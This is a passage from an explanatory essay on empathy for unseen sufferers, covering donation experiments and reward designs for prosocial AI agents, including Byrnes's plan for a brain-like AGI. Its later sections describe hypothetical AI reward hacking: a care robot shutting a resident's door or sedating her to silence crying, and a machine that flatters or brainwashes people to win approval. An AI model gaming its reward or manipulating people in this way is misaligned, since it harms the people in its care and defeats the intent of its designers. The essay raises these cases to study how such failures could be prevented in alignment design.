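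That could simply reflect what people believe about addiction. So in a second experiment, with 405 people, the researchers told half that empathy for the man would be inspiring and rewarding, and the rest that it would be exhausting. Participants told it would be rewarding did not see the addicted man as less human than the ill one. In later papers, Cameron and his colleagues argued that people also avoid empathy and compassion because they take mental effort.

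In *Empathy Is a Moral Force*, Zaki concludes from such findings that if people show little empathy for strangers because they don't want to, rather than because they can't, then changing what they want should widen their concern. He reports that people who believe empathy is a skill they can develop are more willing to try to empathize, especially when they expect it to be painful.

Like Dan with the letter about Maria, the newspaper reader can end an unpleasant feeling by looking away, and giving money may bring her less relief. Suppose that reading about the famine produces a punishment signal of −0.5 in her brain. If she sends $20, the famine goes on, so the signal only improves to −0.45. If she turns the page, the signal goes to 0 and she keeps her money. A brain that learns from such signals will learn to turn the page. If she were reading about a single child she could rescue, giving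 might end the signal too. Doubting that they can make a difference could therefore lead people to look away.

On this account, someone who responds more strongly to the idea of suffering might read fewer reports about it. A low donation would not show that the response had failed to spread, because the reader might have felt nothing, or might have felt enough to stop thinking about the victims, which is the first failure on Byrnes's list.

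People don't always look away from sad children. Small and Verrochi let 187 people choose repeatedly between advertisements showing children and advertisements showing nature. Those who saw sad children were no more likely to switch to nature than those who saw happy ones. But each advertisement lasted only five seconds and nobody asked the viewers for money, so they had little reason to look away.

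### Why people give to statistical victims

In the Rokia experiments, people who read only statistics still gave nearly a quarter of their $5 on average. Their letter had no photograph and named nobody, so an innate detector had nothing to respond to. The response to distress may have spread to the idea of suffering, at about half strength. People could also have given out of principle, a wish for approval, or a habit of putting a dollar in any collection.

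The envelopes were sealed, but each held a receipt that the participant had signed, so some participants may not have felt anonymous. The researchers' measure of feelings also cannot separate these motives. Two of its five questions were about whether people felt a moral responsibility to help and whether giving was appropriate, and someone acting purely on principle would answer yes to both.

Acting on principle can lead people to give more help. Small and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which people decided which patients with AIDS deserved subsidised treatment. When liberals had time to think, they gave as much help to patients they blamed for their infection as to those they didn't. When another task distracted them, they gave less to the patients they blamed. In this case, deliberate thought seems to have made an initially selective response impartial.

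The failed replications are ambiguous in the same way. If people give as much to statistical victims as to a child with a face, their concern may extend so fully to people they can't see that a face adds nothing. Or they may give out of principle, habit or a desire for approval in both cases, in which case the experiment didn't measure the concern it was designed to measure. The second explanation is more likely when the donations are imaginary, because offering $3 that one doesn't have costs nothing.

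Better experiments would use appeals without pictures and change one possible motive at a time:

| Possible motive | What the researchers would change | What we would expect if this motive matters |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Whether anyone, including the researchers, could find out who gave | People give less in secret |
| Principle | Whether people have time to think or must remember a long number | People give less when they can't think |
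| Habit | Whether giving takes a familiar form or needs a fresh decision | People give less when they have to decide afresh |
| Extended response to distress | Whether people have taken a dummy painkiller | People give less after the painkiller, but only to causes that relieve suffering |

The last test builds on the experiment in which people made less effort to spare someone pain after taking a dummy painkiller. It would need a comparison cause, such as a museum, in case the pill made people less generous in general. The test of approval isn't perfect either, since Byrnes thinks others' opinions can still influence people somewhat even when they are sure nobody will find out.

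To separate concern from principle, researchers would also need a choice in which the two conflict. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, had people consider medical projects one at a time, compare two of them, or choose between them. A choice between saving one child and saving eight makes the principle of saving more lives obvious, so people may pick the eight without feeling more for them. A week later, researchers could ask the same people to work at a dull task for one of the two projects, without mentioning the other. People who had chosen the eight on principle might not work at it for long.

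A charity could test whether the response fades by sending some of its donors a written appeal without photographs every month for two years, and asking them to decide each time whether to give. Halfway through, it could send half of them a recording of a hungry child crying, then return to written appeals. If gifts fell before the recording, rose after it and then fell again, the donors' concern would still depend on the cue. If gifts stayed level in both groups, and people gave as much when nobody could know whether they had given, the gifts would be much harder to explain without a lasting response to the idea of hunger or a firm principle.

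## Artificial agents: experiments and design proposals

A human donor may act out of concern, principle, habit or a wish for approval, and researchers can only infer which. Researchers write an artificial agent's reward function themselves, so they can add or remove a reaction to another agent's distress and compare how the agent behaves with and without it.

### A preset concept in a network that learns from scratch

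Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024), in *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, posed the symbol grounding problem for artificial neural networks, which develop different internal representations each time they are trained from scratch. Animals seem to have solved this problem. The researchers mention a beaver, raised indoors since infancy, that built a "dam" out of household objects without being taught how.

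In one experiment, researchers reduced the problem to a reading task. They gave a small network about two million images of single letters, in the order the letters appear in English Wikipedia. They scrambled the pixels and did not label the images. The network had to learn to detect the rare word "fnord".

The network's main preset knowledge was a fixed table of how often each letter follows each other letter in English. For example, *h* follows *t* about 14% of the time. The network guessed the letter in one image, and the table turned that guess into a prediction about the next letter:

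*d*(*y*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *x*) *e*(*x*)

Here *e*(*x*) is the probability the network gave to the first letter being *x*, *P*(*y* | *x*) comes from the table, and *d*(*y*) is the predicted probability that the next letter is *y*. If the network gave *t* a probability of 0.9, that contributed about 0.13 to the predicted probability of *h*. The network then classified the second letter directly from its image, and training brought the prediction and the classification closer together. If the network confused two letters, its predictions would keep conflicting with its classifications of the next image.

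A fixed detector then checked whether five images in a row spelled "fnord". It was right 99.88% of the time with handwritten letters, compared with 50% for guessing. When photographs replaced the letters, with apples for *a* and beds for *f*, it was right 85.49% of the time. The best version that used only the frequencies of single letters reached 69% on the handwriting, partly because letters such as *l* and *h* are about equally common.

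So a designer can pick out a learned concept by its relations to other concepts, without knowing what it will look like or where it will be in the network. A genome might in principle pick out suffering the same way, as whatever tends to follow injury and come before crying. But the alphabet has only 26 letters, and Pickett and colleagues calculate that a similar table for 30,000 words would need almost a billion entries. Their table also came from the same encyclopedia as the training text. Training often got stuck, so they trained 64 copies and kept the best. The network only detects a word. They suggest attaching a reward to the detector, but they did not test that.

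### Agents that feed a partner

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, studied motivation in agents that learned by trial and error. Each agent's drive, *D*, measured how far its own energy was from a preferred level, and its reward at each step was proportional to the fall in *D* since the previous step.

The first task imitated experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, had food and could either eat it or pass it to the Partner, which could do nothing for itself. At each step, an agent with high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, where it stayed until it ate. The run ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row.

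Some Possessors sensed only their own energy, and others could also see the Partner's. Neither kind learned to share, and their runs stayed short. In two further versions, the Partner's drive counted towards the Possessor's own at half weight:

*D* = *D*(Possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(Partner)

These Possessors kept both agents fed. Those that could see the Partner's energy were more likely to pass food when it was low, while the others passed food very often, apparently as a precaution. The results were similar in a corridor, where the Possessor had to fetch the food and carry it back, and in an open field, where both agents could move.

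Seeing the Partner's need was therefore not enough to make the Possessor help. In the first task this was inevitable, since eating, as Yoshida and Man show, is always the best choice for a Possessor whose reward depends only on its own energy. The open field is a better test because either agent could have an accident there and need its partner to feed it, so keeping the partner alive might have benefited the helper too. Agents without the shared drive still didn't learn to help.

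Millidge might have expected an agent's response to its own hunger to generalize to a partner whose hunger it could see. These agents showed no such effect after training, as Byrnes would predict. But they received their own energy levels and their partner's through separate inputs, which made the two easy to tell apart.

Animals can't see each other's energy directly. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), an earlier version of the work, suggested that agents might infer it from emotional behaviour, and the 2025 version tested this. Each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed formula computed from its energy. The formula was the same for both agents. The Possessor learned to work backwards from its own expressions to its own energy, then applied what it had learned to the Partner's expressions. These are the average lengths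 of the runs in the corridor, in steps:

| How the Possessor used the decoded expression | After learning to decode | With an untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| As information only | 342 | 295 |
| As part of its own drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

This is a simple version of Byrnes's interoceptive concept finder. The decoder learned only from the Possessor's own states, which amounts to learning-rate gating, so the Partner's expressions could never make it unlearn anything. The simulated agent had an advantage over a baby, which can't see its own face while it is hungry.

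Helping can be poor evidence of understanding. The untrained decoder turned expressions into meaningless numbers, yet Possessors that shared the resulting "drive" still kept their partners alive much longer than those that only had information. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and say it needs further study.

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) repeats the comparison with an agent simple enough to inspect completely. The agent plans by predicting how each sequence of actions would affect its own internal state. Its distress is its own energy shortfall plus λ times its partner's. In a one-step choice, the agent starts with energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. Eating the food leaves the agent at 0.79 and the partner at 0.19, while passing it on leaves them at 0.54 and 0.44. The agent eats the food if λ is below about 0.91 and passes it on if λ is higher.

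Sanyal then disabled the link between the partner's energy and the agent's distress, or fed it a false reading. Either change stopped the agent from helping, while a sham change made no difference. The partner's death did not end the run, so the agent had no selfish reason to prevent it. With the link intact, the agent helped once λ reached 0.25 if moving and staying alive used little energy, but if they used more, it did not save its partner in time at any λ up to 1.

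In both experiments the agent acts to reduce its own distress, so its motive is closer to personal distress than to concern. Unlike some of Batson's participants, none of the agents could escape that distress. An agent that could switch off its decoder might do that instead of carrying food the length of the corridor.

The experiments also don't cover absent partners, because the partner's state, or an expression of it, was always available to the agents with a shared drive. To test responses to unseen suffering, researchers could hide the partner behind a wall and give the agent only a signal it had learned to associate with a hungry partner. In one version, the decoder would learn from the missing expression as if it meant that all was well. In another, it would stop learning when the expression was missing. If Byrnes is right, only the second agent should keep delivering food.

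### Making self and other overlap on purpose

In self-other overlap training, engineers penalise a language model for differences between its internal activity when it processes a statement about itself and when it processes a matching statement about someone else. They hope mainly to make the model less deceptive.

This method is related to Millidge's idea, but the engineers create the overlap directly, so the method can't show whether the overlap would arise or last without the penalty. It also has nothing equivalent to an innate reaction to cries, so it can't show how such a reaction might extend to absent people.

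*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) describes a small network that could choose to help another character, Toad, and in which the units handling the two characters' distress partly overlapped. One unit that contributed to helping received input from units that handled both characters' distress and from others that distinguished between them. A network would need both kinds of unit, since with complete overlap it couldn't tell which character needed help.

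### Byrnes's plan for a machine

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines that programmers have built a brain-like AGI that is powerful but indifferent to people, and asked him what reward function to write. He would start from Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. He would probably leave out spite by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting permanently on "friend".

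The machine would first need concepts of human feelings that the reward function can recognise. It could have human-like emotions itself and learn to recognise them with a copy of the concept finder. Alternatively, it could watch many videos of people, and programmers would then search its world model for concepts such as misery and label them. Byrnes leans towards the second option. He doubts that programmers could write the concepts by hand, because a concept of misery gets its usefulness from its relations to everything else the machine sees and hears, and the machine has to learn those relations.

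The machine would then have to use these concepts when it notices or thinks about people. Ordinary face and speech recognition software could act as the innate detectors, and the machine might also get a reward for paying attention to people.

Finally, those thoughts would have to produce reward. Byrnes thinks videos could be enough for Sympathy Reward, but that Approval Reward needs live people who react to what the machine does. They might give it problems to solve and praise its answers. Unlike parents, who can't choose whom their teenagers admire, programmers could choose whose approval counts for the machine.

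Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous in a powerful machine. It would make the machine want people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, and Byrnes imagines it satisfying this desire by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward should counteract this by making the machine take pride in respecting what people want. But a machine that seeks approval might flatter people, or even brainwash them into admiring it. Byrnes thinks that some balance between the two rewards could work, but he doesn't know what it is.

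Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, propose a machine that infers other agents' world models, including their preferences, and acts to fulfil those preferences. Such a machine should not put someone on a heroin drip if that person would hate the idea. They also sketch a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics in which agents act cautiously to minimise others' ill-being. Their article is a research plan and does not test the design. The machine would still need some way to tell which things around it have preferences that count.

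### Whom the machine would care about

Byrnes worries that the machine might draw its "moral circle", the set of beings it cares about, too narrowly or too broadly. It could leave people out and treat them as most people treat bacteria, or it might include too much and divert resources from people to the welfare of teddy bears.

A detector for faces and voices could mistakenly respond to a talking doll and fail to respond to a woman who contacts the machine only by text.

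Better detectors would not solve the whole problem. People have a motive to suppress their sympathy, and a machine with similar drives could find it more comfortable to stop thinking of the people it harms as people. Culture also changes what people experience as alive. Byrnes speculates that until some time between about 1300 and 800 BC, adults in the Near East generally experienced realistic images as alive, which would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their statues.

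He would tune the detectors to humans and not to animals. The machine would then treat animals well to the extent that people want it to, and he believes people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice from them. That qualification is important for farm animals, since treating them better usually does require some sacrifice.

### Cannell's crude detectors

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues that a machine would learn what people value without special help, because it would need to know this to predict what they do. The hard part is connecting that knowledge to the machine's own goals, which raises the symbol grounding problem.

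Cannell thinks evolution solved this with what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. An old part of the brain contains a crude innate detector for something, and a newer part gradually learns a much better concept of the same thing. Because the detector and the learned concept tend to be active at the same time, the old circuit can identify the new one and connect to it. The old circuit then benefits from everything the newer part learns afterward. The match has to happen during a particular period of development, and an unusual childhood can cause the wrong match, as when a young bird imprints on the wrong object.

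Byrnes's short-term predictors also learn from crude innate signals. He expects some of them to keep learning throughout life, whereas Cannell emphasises a match made early in life.

Correlation could easily select the wrong concept. Suppose that in 100 moments of a child's life, someone nearby is crying in pain in 20, someone is suffering silently in 10, and nobody is suffering in the other 70. A detector that responds to crying has a correlation of 1 with the concept "someone is crying", but only about 0.76 with "someone is suffering". Correlation would therefore select "someone is crying", and the child's concern would remain tied to crying. Cannell's theory might avoid this if the match happens before the child distinguishes the two concepts and the early concept later develops into one of suffering.

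As a shortcut for machines, Cannell proposes that engineers train some early agents in a simulated world, locate the parts of their networks that represent what other agents value, and use those parts as the detectors in the next generation. These detectors would respond to what others value rather than to the sound of crying. Each agent would begin with selfish goals that help it learn, such as curiosity and gaining control over its surroundings, and become altruistic by the end of its development. Cannell admits that this change could be tricky to time.

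He would test the agents in simulated worlds without modern technology, so that they couldn't work out that they were in a simulation. This makes the test safer and the agents' behaviour more genuine, but it also makes the results less informative, because an agent that treats its neighbours well in a simulated village may behave differently once it learns about computers and realises that it could copy itself.

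### A robot that can shut the door

Suppose a nursing home robot loses one point for every minute its microphone picks up crying. One night a resident is in pain. If the robot does nothing, she will cry for 30 minutes and it will lose 30 points. If it fetches a nurse, she will cry for another ten minutes and it will lose 10. If it shuts her door, it will hear only one more minute of crying and lose one point. A robot that learns from this reward will therefore learn to shut the door.

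The programmers could instead base the reward on what the robot believes. They add a predictor that has learned, from many earlier nights, to use the robot's belief that someone is in pain to predict the signal that crying produces. The robot now loses a point for every minute it believes Ruth is in pain, whether or not it can hear her. If it shuts the door, it still loses the full 30 points, so it fetches the nurse.

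This works only while the predictor stays accurate. If it keeps learning from the microphone, each silent minute behind the closed door lowers the penalty for Ruth's pain. With the learning rule from the first section and a learning rate of 0.2, the penalty falls from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.64, and so on. The robot would lose only about 5 points in total over thirty minutes behind the door, so shutting the door would again score better than fetching the nurse.

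Suppose programmers stop a robot's predictor from learning before they let the robot control any doors. The next month, a man moves in whose illness keeps his face still and his voice very quiet. The robot reads in his medical notes that he is in severe pain, but the predictor never learned to react to medical notes. The predictor does react to a crying doll that another resident brings, so the robot spends the night comforting the doll and neglects the man.

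Byrnes describes a "visceral reaction updating dilemma" about whether a machine should keep learning from a signal. If it does, it will eventually reach situations in which the signal no longer means what its designers intended, perhaps because of technology the machine itself has invented. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become unreliable once someone optimises for it. If the machine stops learning from the signal, its other concepts will keep changing until what it learned from the signal no longer means what it did.

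If the predictor learned only when Ruth was in view, as in Byrnes's account of the human brain, the door would no longer be a problem. But the robot could give her a drug that keeps her still and silent without relieving her pain. The predictor would then learn from her calm face that nothing was wrong.

A machine that learned about misery from its own emotions would be harder to fool in this way, because changing Ruth's face would not change what the machine feels. The programmers would have to give it something like human emotions. Byrnes suspects these might have to include a little spite, at least during training, since a machine that had never felt an emotion might fail to recognise it in others.

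He used to associate pausing with kindness, partly because of his thought experiment about the distant aliens. He now thinks that pausing by itself leads to phobias and risk aversion. For example, a robot could learn a permanent dread of closed doors without caring about Ruth. In his revised view, the aliens are protected because the reward depends on the belief that they are happy.

Byrnes rejected one plan after another because he found both sides of the dilemma unacceptable. He then decided this was a mistake, because people face the same dilemma and would face it even if AGI were impossible. If designers have to choose, he thinks they should mostly let the machine keep learning, as people do.

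He would also delay some of the danger by having the first such machine think about the risks of AI and advise people instead of acting on its own. It would then help with the problem before new technology changed the world. Even so, he accepts that philosophical reasoning alone could drastically change its concepts. He hopes the machine would foresee threats to its values and protect them, but this helps only if those values are good to begin with.

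### Objections to copying human concern

Nobody has confirmed that the circuit Byrnes proposes exists in the human brain. Programmers could still build and test it in a machine, since a design can work even if the brain does something else. But if Byrnes is wrong about the brain, human kindness is no longer evidence that his design would produce kindness. He treats human instincts as a starting point and calls his new ideas "in great need of more scrutiny".

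The machine would also lack a human body, human peers and a human childhood. Byrnes raises this objection himself, and says we can't assume that the same drives would lead to the same behaviour. Videos and conversation might replace some of the missing experience, but they would not replace growing up among equals who can punish dishonesty or withdraw their friendship, and a very powerful machine would have little to fear from anyone.

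Byrnes sets out his doubts about this as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that people behave well partly because they might get caught, and that they go wrong when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist answers that people can take pride in honesty even when nobody would find out, and can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Byrnes concludes that such pride can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the machine develops it in the right way. He thinks a machine that enjoys understanding things might come to take pride in telling the truth, but he is unsure how this would work.

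An artificial agent that copied human concern exactly would also copy its gaps, such as the neglect of distant strangers. Byrnes agrees that human instincts "leave something to be desired" and wants to change them in the design. But each change makes the design less like the human example that was supposed to show it could work.

He replies that some people do have the motives he is looking for. If people can bring about a good future, a machine similar enough to them should be able to as well. But people differ greatly, so he next plans to study how the strength of innate drives shapes adult personality. He hopes this will help programmers choose the right settings for a machine. He is not very confident in the overall plan, and he expects even the version he likes best to fail, though the alternatives seem even worse to him.
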